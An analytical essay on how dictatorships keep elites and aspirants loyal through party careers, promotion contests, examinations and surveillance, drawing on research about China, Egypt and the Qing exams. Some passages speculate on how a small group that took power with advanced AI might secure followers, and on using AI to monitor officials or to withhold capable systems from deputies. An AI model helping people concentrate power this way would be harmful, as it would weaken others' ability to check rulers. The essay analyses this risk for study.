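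The membership figures don't measure loyalty. A student who joins to get a job may privately despise the party, but on Svolik's account this matters little as long as she would be worse off if it fell. The Soviet party enrolled a similar share of adults shortly before it lost power.

### State employees who never join

A government can create similar dependence among people outside the party by employing them. Bryn Rosenfeld argues in *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) that whether a growing middle class demands democracy, as political scientists have often expected, depends on who employs its members. Using surveys from post-communist countries, she finds that middle-class people who work for the state support democracy less than those who work in the private sector.

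Surveys are a weak guide to opinion under a dictatorship, and state employees have more reason than most to hide what they think. But Rosenfeld also studied what people did, in a 2017 article that compared people interviewed at Russian demonstrations against electoral fraud with the wider population. Professionals employed by the state were significantly less likely to take part, even after she adjusted for ideology. She estimated that if they had turned out at the same rate as professionals in private firms, another 90,000 people would have protested.

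Cautious people may choose state jobs in the first place, which would account for some of the difference. A teacher's salary gives her something to lose every month, but it costs the government a full wage, unlike a late reward for years of unpaid service. This kind of dependence keeps people away from demonstrations, but it doesn't make them work for the regime as Soviet activists did.

### Do party regimes last longer?

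In 1999, the political scientist Barbara Geddes compared the lifespans of dictatorships that were single-party, military, personalist (in which one individual controls policy and appointments) or a mixture of these. Single-party regimes lasted about 23 years on average, personalist ones about 15 and military ones about nine. She argued that all the factions in a ruling party are better off if they stay united than if they split, whereas many officers care more about the unity of the armed forces than about governing, so they give up power when politics divides them.

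Rewards that come late in a career make people loyal to the organisation that provides them, which may be able to function without the ruler. Armies promote people slowly, control every appointment and enforce discipline more strictly than any party. Yet military rulers lose office more often than other dictators, and fellow officers remove most of them. The likely reason is that an officer's career doesn't depend on the regime. A colonel usually keeps the same rank if the generals hand power to civilians.

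Magaloni studied autocracies between 1950 and 2000. She distinguished single-party regimes from what she calls hegemonic-party regimes, such as Mexico's, where one party dominates but others hold some seats. The table's last column gives the share of regimes that were still the same type a year later.

| Type of regime | Survived beyond ten years | Time until half had ended | Same type a year later |
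|---|---|---|---|
| Single-party | 95% | About 30 years | 95.0% |
| Hegemonic-party | Nearly 75% | About 20 years | 93.4% |
| Military | Under 10% | 5 years | 89.6% |

The size of the gap differs between the columns. If the yearly figures applied every year for a decade, about 60 percent of single-party regimes and 33 percent of military ones would remain, a much smaller gap than 95 percent against less than 10. The results needn't match, because a regime's risk of ending can change with age, but they leave the size of the party's advantage uncertain. The figures could also understate how long ruling parties last. Nearly two-fifths of the yearly exits from single-party rule were changes to hegemonic-party rule, often when a government legalised other parties in the 1990s, and the same party may have stayed in power.

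They also don't show that careers were the cause. Magaloni classified a regime as single-party if one party held every seat in the legislature, regardless of whether that party or the dictator decided who got them.

### Revolutions and founders

The Soviet, Mexican and Chinese parties all came out of revolutions, and this may explain why they lasted so long better than the careers they offered. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Beyond Patronage* (2012) that jobs and favours hold a party together in normal times but not in a crisis, when members begin to doubt that the party will survive to reward them. A long and violent struggle leaves stronger sources of unity, including shared identities, leaders with great authority and an army that the party created.

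"Beyond Patronage", by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, compares four African ruling parties. Kenya's and Zambia's relied on patronage, suffered major defections and lost power in elections. Mozambique's and Zimbabwe's had fought guerrilla wars, and they survived severe crises. In 2008, amid hyperinflation, Zimbabwe's President Robert Mugabe lost the first round of the presidential election. Security forces and party militias then attacked opposition supporters, and his party stayed in power.

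This objection is strong, but careers still matter. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 without having fought a revolutionary war, and Malaysia's dominant party held power from independence in 1957 until 2018. Revolutionary veterans also die, and their party must then keep the loyalty of people who never fought for it. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers every ruling party in the world from 1940 to 2015, supports both views, confirming that ruling parties make autocracies more stable and that their origins affect how long they last.

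In *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, Meng (2019) found that most ruling parties in dictatorships worldwide between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader, including many that other researchers had classified as leading single-party regimes. A young member of such a party would have been wrong to count on a reward in 20 years' time. Magaloni may well be right that strong parties prolong dictatorships, but few dictators have one.

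A small group that took power with the help of advanced AI would probably resemble these founder-led parties at first. Unless it took over an existing party, its recruits could not judge it by a long record of promotions and would not be united by having fought a war together. So it would probably have to pay them sooner, which costs more and leaves them with less to lose later. This inference from human regimes assumes that recruits expect the leader to die or leave office during their own careers.

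Guinea and Tanzania illustrate how much the founder's choices matter. Both had socialist single-party regimes under leaders who had brought them to independence. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled Guinea until he died in March 1984. About a week later, the army seized power and dissolved his party. In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere accepted term limits and rules for choosing a successor. He gave up the presidency in 1985, and his party still governs the country.

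## Do promotion contests keep ambitious people loyal?

A ruling party usually has more candidates than posts. If it drew lots, each candidate would have a reason to want the regime to survive, but no reason to outwork the others. Most parties make candidates compete instead. Economists call the contest a tournament if rewards depend on rank rather than absolute performance. For example, a governor whose province's economy grows by 8 percent beats a rival whose province grows by 7 percent but loses to one whose province grows by 9.

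### How hard do the rivals try?

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president of a company, although his skills can't have tripled that day. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) explains the raise as a prize, whose main purpose is to make people in junior positions work harder for the chance to win it.

Their basic model has two equally able workers. Each one's output is her effort plus luck, and the one with more output gets the larger prize, however small the margin. Extra effort changes the result only if the two would otherwise have finished almost level. Each worker therefore adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals the gap between the prizes multiplied by the density of luck at a tie:

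C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here C′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's prizes, and g(0) is the probability density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck.

Suppose effort e imposes a burden of e²/2 on a worker, so the marginal burden is e, and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two workers' luck then has a standard deviation of about 14.1 and a density of 0.028 at zero. A prize gap of 100 therefore produces effort of about 100 × 0.028, or 2.8. If the standard deviation of each worker's luck doubles to 20, effort halves to 1.4, because extra effort is less likely to decide who wins.

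Effort in a promotion contest depends only on the gap between what winners and losers get. Prizes of 100 and 0 draw as much effort as prizes of 150 and 50, so long as people are still willing to enter. A ruler who can't offer winners better posts could therefore get the same effort by making life worse for losers, provided that contestants have no better option elsewhere.

The two workers would both be better off if they agreed to make no effort. Each would still have an even chance of winning, and would save the 4 units that an effort of 2.8 costs. But if only one broke the agreement and worked as before, he would win 58 percent of the time, gaining 8 units at a cost of 4. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants neither communicate nor collude, but officials who have known one another for 20 years may do both.

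Promotion contests make sense for jobs where it is hard to measure how much someone has achieved but fairly easy to tell who did better, which is probably true of governing a province. Where an employer can easily observe effort, Lazear and Rosen expect an ordinary wage to work best. Salespeople, whose output is easy to count, typically earn a commission on each sale.

### Sabotage and distrust

In the example, a worker gains as much by reducing her rival's output by one unit as by raising her own by one. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Lazear argued that a narrower pay gap can be worthwhile because it discourages sabotage, even though it also discourages effort.

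In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm had student volunteers prepare letters and envelopes, then assess one another's work. When the best worker could win a bonus, people marked down their colleagues' output, and expecting unfair marks made them work less hard. Chinese officials face a similar temptation. According to Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), an official's merit rating depends on the opinions of peers and subordinates as well as superiors, and some of those peers may want the same post.

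Sabotage wastes effort, but a ruler may welcome the distrust that comes with it. Suppose two generals have an even chance of winning a command worth 100 units. If one invites the other to join a plot, the other can report him and be certain of the command, which raises its expected value to him from 50 units to 100. Both can see this, so neither confides in the other. A contest may therefore make it harder for ambitious people to resist together, as well as giving each of them something to lose.

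This is an inference from the model. The envelope experiment measured sabotage at work, and none of its participants had to decide whether to join a revolt. Rivals can also come to trust each other, especially if they have served in the same place for years.

### What gets Chinese officials promoted?

Much of the evidence on promotion contests comes from China. Each province, city and county has a party secretary, its most senior official, and a lower-ranking head of government. The authorities publish growth figures at every level. Many economists came to believe that the party promotes the leaders whose areas grow fastest, and that this contest helps explain China's long boom.

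Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that faster growth made top provincial leaders more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs between 1979 and 1995. But Tao and colleagues (2010) extended the period to 2002 and found that growth no longer had any effect.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) studied more senior officials, the members of the party's Central Committee between 1982 and 2002. They recorded whether each member had worked or studied with the party's general secretary, or came from the same place. These connections predicted who advanced, while economic growth did not.

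Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) argued that strong performance helps a leader's chance of promotion more when he has connections. They studied Chinese provincial leaders between 1993 and 2009 and counted someone as connected if he had ties to a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. A one-standard-deviation increase in growth raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. They suggested that a patron can safely promote a capable person whom he also trusts.

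The answer may also depend on rank. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared promotions in provinces, cities and counties between 1999 and 2007. Good economic results helped county leaders get promoted, but provincial party secretaries with good results were less likely to be promoted. Ties to the party secretary one level up helped party secretaries in both provinces and counties.

Su and Tao followed provincial party secretaries and governors over a much longer period, from 1978 to 2020. In an average year, about 11 percent of them were promoted. Leaders whose provinces had outpaced national growth by one standard deviation were 0.3 percentage points less likely to be promoted, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about 2 points less likely to 1.5 points more likely, so growth may bring a small reward but not a large one. Su and Tao add that work achievement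 is only one of five parts of the official assessment, which has no formal link to promotion.

Provincial leaders who had once worked with the country's current top leader were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be promoted. Sharing his birthplace or university made no clear difference. The connected officials might have been more able, so Su and Tao also compared each official's chances before and after a change of top leader. For example, a governor who had once worked with Xi Jinping became connected when Xi took over, but his abilities stayed the same. In this comparison, the advantage was 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 5 to 30.

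They see this as patronage, in which leaders prefer followers they trust to more capable strangers. They note, only as suggestive evidence, that 44 percent of connected officials had a university education, compared with 57 percent of unconnected ones. But the comparison can't show whether a new leader promotes former colleagues because he trusts them or because he has watched them work and knows which ones are good.

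The evidence that city leaders are promoted for economic growth is weaker than it once seemed. In *Essays in Chinese political economy* (2020), Wiebe found no relationship between the two, however he defined growth or promotion. He also replicated five earlier studies and found that their results for city leaders did not hold under reasonable changes in method, though he did find some evidence for county leaders. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, a 2021 discussion of this work, Wiebe adds that a promotion tournament may not be needed to explain China's boom. The country had an educated workforce, a capable state and political stability, and local governments may have pursued growth because they needed the tax revenue.

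Officials can also please their superiors with favours. Chen and Kung (2019) found that firms tied to the families of Politburo members bought land from local governments at less than half the usual price, and that provincial party secretaries who gave the discounts were more likely to win promotion. Manso (2025) found in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?* that nearly a third of the 1.2 million land sales in the data were exact duplicates, but removing them reduced the estimated discount only from 57 to 55 percent. The discounts were evidently real, but they may not have caused the promotions, because secretaries with powerful friends may have been more likely to rise anyway.

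Su and Tao compared 15 studies of promotions among Chinese officials. All three studies that included county leaders found that economic growth improved their chances of promotion. The results for provincial leaders vary with the period, the post and the method. Twelve studies measured connections, and nine of them found that connections helped at least some officials. One found that sharing a home town or university with a Politburo member was a disadvantage.

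County leaders probably do compete for promotion by producing economic growth, but growth has a weak influence at best on promotions higher up. Provincial leaders seem to compete for a patron's confidence instead, which ties them to the patron more than to the party. All these studies measured who won promotion, and none tested whether competing for it made anyone more loyal.

### Why would a ruler want a mediocre deputy?

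County leaders can't overthrow the government, so the party can safely promote the most capable of them. But capable officials closer to the top are a danger to the ruler. Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain why in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, using a model of a dictator and his deputy.

The dictator faces a challenge, such as a coup. A weak challenge fails whatever the deputy does, while a strong one succeeds only if he changes sides. The deputy always recognises a strong challenge but may mistake a weak one for a strong one, and less competent deputies make this mistake more often. The plotters offer him a bribe to change sides, which he collects only if they win. The dictator punishes him for switching only if they lose.

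Let θ be the share of challenges that are weak, λ the chance that the deputy recognises a weak one, and c the cost of the punishment to him. A deputy who thinks that the challenge is strong will betray the dictator for any bribe larger than

c(1 − λ) × θ/(1 − θ).

Suppose that half of all challenges are weak and that a deputy who joins a weak one loses 100 in punishment. A poor deputy recognises only one weak challenge in five. When he thinks the plotters are strong, he is right only 56 percent of the time, so he will join them only if success would bring him more than 80. A good deputy recognises nine weak challenges in ten. He is right 91 percent of the time and will join for anything over 10. The good deputy raises fewer false alarms for the dictator, but plotters can win him over with a much smaller reward.

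In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) links a subordinate's loyalty to his prospects after the dictator falls. A capable minister has less to fear from a change of ruler because he may be useful to the next one too.

Historical evidence supports the trade-off. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Bai and Zhou on China's Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976, when purges replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. They also cite Mattingly's study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army, which found that the leadership favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience when its concerns shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones.

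Rulers resolve the trade-off in different ways. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the deputy may try to seize power. Most rulers in the model choose a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very competent ruler can risk a very competent deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü for most of his time in power. A ruler who is incompetent, or whose position is extremely lucrative, may do without a deputy. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister.

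A ruler who promotes officials strictly on results will promote the people he has most reason to fear. If he promotes on loyalty alone, officials gain nothing by working hard. On this reading, the pattern that Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found is a compromise in which China's leaders reward results mainly among people they already trust.

### Elections as contests for spoils

A ruler can also leave the choice of winners to voters. In Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, members of parliament had little influence over policy, but a seat brought useful contacts, opportunities for corruption and immunity from prosecution. Lisa Blaydes argues in *Elections and Distributive Politics in Mubarak's Egypt* (2011) that elections were a way to share out these benefits among the elite. The regime did not have to pick every winner, and candidates paid for their own campaigns and gifts to voters.

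Mubarak's National Democratic Party did not need its official candidates to win. In 2005 they won only about a third of the seats, but the party then took back members who had won as independents and ended up with about 70 percent. A losing candidate could blame a rival or the voters and hope to do better next time.

Ellen Lust-Okar's *Elections under Authoritarianism* (2006) and later work describe a similar system in Jordan, which she calls competitive clientelism. The king appoints the government, and parliament has little say over policy, so voters look for a member who can use personal connections, which Jordanians call *wasta*, to get them a job or a permit. Only someone on good terms with the ministries can do this, so voters have a reason to choose candidates close to the regime, and the regime's opponents have less reason to run. The monarchy can get a cooperative parliament this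 way without falsifying many votes.

Promotion contests keep people loyal only if they want what the ruler is offering. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, won about a fifth of the seats in Egypt's 2005 election, but this didn't make it support Mubarak. Successful candidates also build a personal following, which an appointed official may never have.

Few people can hope to enter parliament, but an examination can offer many more a chance of advancement. In *Meritocracy as Authoritarian Cooptation*, Liu argues that China's civil service examination wins over ordinary citizens by making them more hopeful about rising.

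### What would AI change?

Advanced AI might give a ruler a much better idea of how well his officials perform. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied how Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of performance that mayors couldn't manipulate did not predict promotion. They conclude that the government most likely wanted to reward good work but underestimated how easily mayors could misreport it. An AI system that relied on the mayors' own figures would have the same weakness, but one that used independent evidence, such as hospital records or satellite images, would be harder to fool.

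Better measurement reduces the role of luck in a tournament. The table extends the earlier example, keeping the prize gap at 100, and adds a contest in which one rival starts 10 units ahead.

| Luck (standard deviation for each rival) | Effort of equal rivals | Effort of each rival if one starts 10 ahead | Favourite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 64% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 76% |
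| 5 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 92% |
| 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 99% |

Equal rivals work harder as luck matters less, but only up to a point. In the bottom row, each spends 44 units on effort for an even chance of winning 100. If the standard deviation falls below about 2.8, the contest breaks down, because a rival who expects the other to work this hard does better by hardly trying. Lazear and Rosen likewise found that contests are feasible only if chance plays a significant part.

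If a ruler measures performance exactly and one rival is clearly better, both stop trying because they know who will win. The ruler could handicap the favourite to keep the contest close, but he would then sometimes promote the weaker candidate. If he mainly wants people to keep hoping for promotion, he may prefer a vague standard to an exact one.

He might also give up contests altogether. If he could use AI to cheaply monitor how hard each official works, he could pay for effort directly. Officials would then have less reason to sabotage or distrust one another, but that might also make it easier for them to resist together.

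Measuring loyalty could be more valuable to a ruler than measuring performance, because it would let him appoint capable people whom he now has to reject. But in Egorov and Sonin's model, a deputy's loyalty depends on what plotters offer him. The good deputy in the example stays if they offer him 5 and leaves if they offer 50. An AI system that assessed his attitudes when he was appointed couldn't predict what somebody would offer him three years later. To protect the ruler, it would have to detect the deal in time for him to stop it.

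AI might instead supply the competence, so that a ruler could appoint loyal but mediocre officials and leave the difficult work to machines. Whether this makes him safer depends on whom the AI advises. If it advises only him, he can tell weak threats from strong ones without a clever deputy, and much of the trade-off between loyalty and competence disappears. If it also advises the deputy, a deputy who judged the plotters' chances poorly can now judge them well, and the bribe needed to win him over falls from 80 to 10. A cautious ruler would therefore keep the best systems from his officials, who would do their jobs less well without them.

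In Gehlbach's model, rulers are more likely to do without a deputy when holding power is very profitable, because any deputy would be tempted to seize power. If AI greatly increased those profits and could do the deputy's work, the deputy's post might disappear, along with the contest to fill it.

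## What happens when people stop believing they can rise?

Few people compete to become a governor or a minister. Most stay outside the elite, and many of them accept its privileges because they hope that they or their children will share them one day. This hope may be hard to sustain if AI takes over the work through which ambitious people used to rise.

### Waiting in the tunnel

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, explain this hope with a traffic jam. A driver is stuck in the left lane of a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, he cheers up because he expects his own lane to move next, which they call the tunnel effect. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect foul play and may eventually cross the double line between the lanes. People who fall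 behind during an economic boom may likewise tolerate inequality for a while, but only because they expect to catch up.

In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half the residents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said that the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves, usually because friends or other Brazilians had found jobs. Such surveys show that people can be hopeful without getting richer, but not that hope kept anyone from rebelling.

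*Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (Bénabou and Ok, 2001) shows that most people can reasonably *expect* to end up richer than average, even though they can't all do so. Hope of this kind therefore doesn't require self-deception. The paper models voters deciding whether to tax the rich for years to come. The result holds if people with higher incomes today can also expect higher incomes in the future, but each further step up adds less to what they can expect.

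Suppose a third of families earn 10, a third earn 40 and a third earn 100, so the average is 50. The table gives invented chances for their children.

| Parents' income | Child earns 10 | Child earns 40 | Child earns 100 | Child's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 28 |
| 40 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 58 |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 64 |

The children again divide into equal thirds, so nobody expects society to get richer. A proposal to share all of today's income equally would pass, because the poorest two-thirds of families would gain. But a proposal to share their children's incomes equally would fail, because the middle families would vote against it. Their children can expect 58 and would get only 50 under equal sharing.

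Middle families' opposition to sharing depends on places at the top becoming free. Suppose the richest third's children had a 70 percent chance of staying there, and the middle families' chance of joining them fell from 40 to 20 percent. A middle child who missed out would still have an income of 40, but the expected income of middle children would drop to 46. The middle families would then vote for sharing, even though the average income is still 50 and nobody has become poorer yet.

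Bénabou and Ok found some support for this in American data, where most people's expected income about 20 years ahead was above the average. But they also found the wish for insurance against bad luck probably outweighs this effect. In the example, a middle parent who cares equally about every doubling of income would value the child's gamble at only about 44, so would prefer a certain 50.

### The end of China's examination

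Routes into the elite usually change slowly, so it is hard to see what happens when one closes, but China closed its main route in a day. For over 1,300 years, emperors had recruited officials through written examinations, which in later centuries mostly tested the Confucian classics. Men who passed the entry level joined the lower gentry. They no longer paid taxes or faced corporal punishment, and they could earn a living as teachers, secretaries to officials or managers of local affairs. About two million men registered for each sitting and about 30,000 passed. If all had the same chance, a man who tried ten times would have had about a 14 percent chance of passing.

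In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase out the examinations over ten years. Japan then defeated Russia, and reformers credited Japan's modern schools for the victory. On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished the examinations at once. The government began to favour men with a foreign education, which few ordinary families could afford.

Bai and Jia (2016) tested whether the abolition of China's civil service exam in 1905 pushed people towards revolution in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*. Each of China's 262 prefectures, the districts below a province, had a fixed quota of entry-level passes. The government set the quotas in crude steps, most often 8, 12, 15 or 20 for a county, and revised them only once after 1724, so they didn't keep up with population. Men in some prefectures therefore had much better chances of passing than similar men elsewhere, and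 lost more when the exam was abolished.

In their 2015 working paper, Bai and Jia traced 1,277 members of revolutionary groups to their home prefectures and compared recruitment before and after the abolition in 1905. Over the whole period, the chance that a prefecture produced at least one recorded revolutionary in a given year averaged 16 percent. If one prefecture had twice another's quota per person, its chance rose by about 7.7 percentage points more after the abolition. Quotas had made no difference before then. Prefectures with twice the quota were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in the revolution of 1911, which ended imperial rule. The average chance of an early uprising was about 15 percent. This result is weaker evidence because there is no earlier period to compare it with.

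The table lists the main rival explanations and how Bai and Jia checked them.

| Rival explanation | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| High-quota prefectures were always more rebellious | Quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 took place |
| Another shock, such as Japan's victory, stirred up revolt | Shocks in 1895, 1898 and 1901 had no similar effect in Guangdong province, and the 1905 effect was no larger where Japan had enclaves |
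| The state was losing control | Provinces with higher quotas showed no unusual change in tax revenue |
| The existing gentry rebelled to defend their position | Entry-level quotas mattered, while the chance of rising from the gentry to high office did not |
| Modern education spread revolutionary ideas | Prefectures with more students in Japan produced more revolutionaries, but this link was no stronger after 1905 |

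Quotas might still have reflected something unmeasured, such as political connections, so Bai and Jia also used differences in quotas that came from geography and chance. Prefectures with many small rivers tended to contain more counties, each with its own quota. Prefectures whose candidates had improved shortly before the first regional quotas were set, in the fifteenth century, also received larger quotas. Estimates based on these differences were about twice as large as the original estimates.

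The timing is not clear-cut because revolutionaries officially founded the largest group, the Revolutionary Alliance, in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition. Quotas did not predict who joined it in July and August but did predict who joined afterwards, though two months is a short period for comparison. The records also lack information on which revolutionaries had studied for the examination, although the Alliance's median member was 24, about the average age at which men passed the entry level.

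Lost hope probably made revolution more attractive, especially where people could organise. The effect was smaller in prefectures divided between several dialects, which is consistent with collective action being harder there. But Bai and Jia can't separate the loss of future prospects from anger over years of wasted study. Disappointed candidates also didn't bring down the dynasty alone, since the 1911 revolution began with a mutiny by soldiers in Wuchang.

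### Did the examination keep emperors in power?

Dynasties before the last one kept the examination open, which may have protected them. Huang and Yang, in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, report that Chinese rulers lasted much longer, and were much less likely to lose their thrones, as the examination system developed between the seventh and tenth centuries. Most of the improvement came from fewer conflicts within the elite, while conflicts between elites and commoners changed less. Chinese emperors became more secure without giving up power, whereas European kings in the same period did so by sharing it with nobles.

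Huang and Yang explain this using records of 12,752 candidates from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). Family background had no clear effect on results at the first two levels, where examiners marked papers anonymously. At the highest level, candidates from wealthier families did worse. Huang and Yang suspect that the court marked them down to keep power away from men with land and money of their own. On this account, the examination gave commoners hope and also filled the government with people who owed their position to the emperor.

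The Ming candidates lived centuries after rulers became more secure, so their results can show how the examination system worked but not that it caused the change. Examinations also couldn't protect a dynasty from every threat, since the Ming was still holding them when it fell in 1644.

### Too many aspirants

An examination with two million candidates and 30,000 places also creates many disappointed people. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, failed it repeatedly, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus, and led the Taiping Rebellion, in which tens of millions died. The court responded partly by raising the exam quotas of areas that supported its side.

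Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, calls this danger "elite overproduction". In *End Times* (2023) he compares it to a game of musical chairs with more and more players but no more chairs. Some of the losers become a counter-elite, with the education, money or contacts to lead an angry public. He thinks the risk is greatest when ordinary people's living standards are also falling and the state is short of money. In 2010 he forecast that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020.

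Turchin's forecast looked good after that year's riots and disputed election, but one success is a weak test of a theory meant to cover centuries. It is also unclear who counts as an aspirant. His measures for America include the numbers of lawyers and very rich people, many of whom have no interest in political office. If researchers can choose the measure after a crisis, they will usually find one that had been rising.

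China's examination doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim. It failed the great majority of its candidates for centuries, often in peaceful times, and the number of candidates didn't suddenly rise in 1905. People who failed still had something to lose as long as they could sit the next examination, but in 1905 trying again became pointless. Turchin could reply that fixed quotas and a growing population had been building up pressure for decades, and both explanations may be true.

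### AI and the first rung

In the United States, the usual way into the elite has been a well-paid career. In *The End of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) use the term "homoploutic" for people who are in the top tenth both by income from work and by income from property. About 3 percent of Americans qualify, a share that has grown steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico, where well-paid doctors and lawyers rarely own enough to qualify, the figure is below 1 percent.

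This class gives a talented student a reason to accept great inequality, because a high salary can let her buy assets of her own. According to the essay's Italian edition, the forty-year arrangement that gave the same people the best jobs and much of the income from wealth is ending. If AI lowers the value of professional work, a 50-year-old partner in a law firm still has her shares and her house, while the student has neither. The loss would then fall mainly on people who hoped to join the elite, as it did in China in 1905.

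There are early signs that starting a career has become harder. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) draws on payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment hasn't collapsed. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

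Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Economists at Google attributed an earlier version of the finding to higher interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) cites studies from Denmark and Australia that find little evidence that AI caused weaker entry-level hiring.

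Leigh also describes evidence that AI can help beginners. It raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. In a randomised experiment, it closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more- and less-educated workers. Someone without a degree might find it easier to rise if employers still wanted to hire her.

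So AI may have begun to make some professions harder to enter, but nobody has shown that it has closed any of them to newcomers. Even if it did, Americans might not revolt. According to a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Socialist Project's *The American Dream, We Hardly Knew You*, nearly 70 percent of people said that the American dream no longer held true or never had. Unlike most of Qing China's subjects, Americans can still express their disappointment in elections.

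The change has also been much slower than the one in 1905, when every candidate learned on the same day, from Cixi's decree, that his studies were useless. A graduate who gets no reply to her job applications can't tell whether her profession is disappearing or she has been unlucky, and she may not know how many others are in the same position.

### Could rulers invent new ladders?

A law firm has little reason to hire people whose work AI can do more cheaply, but a ruler might hire them anyway because he also gets their loyalty. He could keep thousands of officials employed with nothing useful to do. Careers outside his control would then disappear first. This would strengthen his position for a while, because more people would want to serve him if there were fewer good jobs elsewhere. But he would also disappoint more applicants than ever.

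The chance to rise in status can keep people striving even if it doesn't lead to useful work. Most of China's gentry never held office, and a man could pass the examination without learning anything about engineering, science or warfare. The hope of privileged status was enough to keep millions of men studying. A small group with advanced AI could set up similar contests in scholarship, sport or public service and give the winners titles, better homes or access to the people in charge.

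Imperial China took great care to make its examination contest believable. Clerks copied out the essays so that examiners couldn't recognise a candidate's handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in one province for selling degrees. People could still tolerate some corruption, and commoners kept studying even after the late Qing government began selling lower degrees itself. But an invented contest would have no such history. Its organisers would also have to leave the result in some doubt, because rivals in a tournament stop trying once they know who will win.

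Such a system of titles would also cost the ruler more than the Chinese examination did. The gentry earned much of their living from teaching, administration and secretarial work, which AI might do instead. A title that no longer helped its holder earn a living would be worth little unless the ruler paid for its privileges himself. Handing out more titles wouldn't make up for this, because a title confers no status if everyone has one.

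The Qing court abolished its civil service examinations because it needed people with modern skills to compete with Japan and the West. Rulers whose AI already supplied those skills would not have that reason to end a contest that taught nothing useful. They would keep it open only as long as they thought disappointed candidates could harm them.

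## Do rulers reward less when surveillance improves?

If a ruler can't tell which disappointed people might harm him, he has to reward many who never would. Better surveillance would let him focus on the dangerous few and either pay or imprison them. China has built such surveillance in stages since the early 2000s, and researchers have measured some of the ways its local governments used it.

### The dictator's dilemma

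Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator cannot use threats or money to find out whether people truly admire him. In his example, Greek cities that held music contests used to send the Roman emperor Nero every prize for lyre playing. Nero invited their envoys to private dinners and concluded that only the Greeks really listened. Fear makes it harder for a dictator to know whom to punish and whom to reward, because people hide their opposition.

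Wintrobe concluded that powerful dictators therefore have more reason to feel insecure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) finds that this is only partly true. In its model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. People always cheer a popular ruler, but fear may make them cheer an unpopular one too. The ruler can then call out his security forces, which has drawbacks for him but keeps him in power. If he doesn't, the opposition may challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

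Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and the opposition challenges him only if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens after the crowd cheers.

| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler they cheer is popular | Cost of calling out the forces (share of the value of power) | Result |
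|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | The opposition believes the cheering and does nothing |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | The ruler gambles on being popular, and falls 43% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 20% | The ruler calls out the forces every time, even if he is popular |

The ruler is in most danger at moderate levels of repression, when fear has made public cheering an unreliable sign of support but deploying security forces is still expensive. Nicolae Ceaușescu took this kind of risk and lost. Tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square in 1968. He expected the same in December 1989, but the crowd that party officials had assembled jeered at him, and he was executed four days later.

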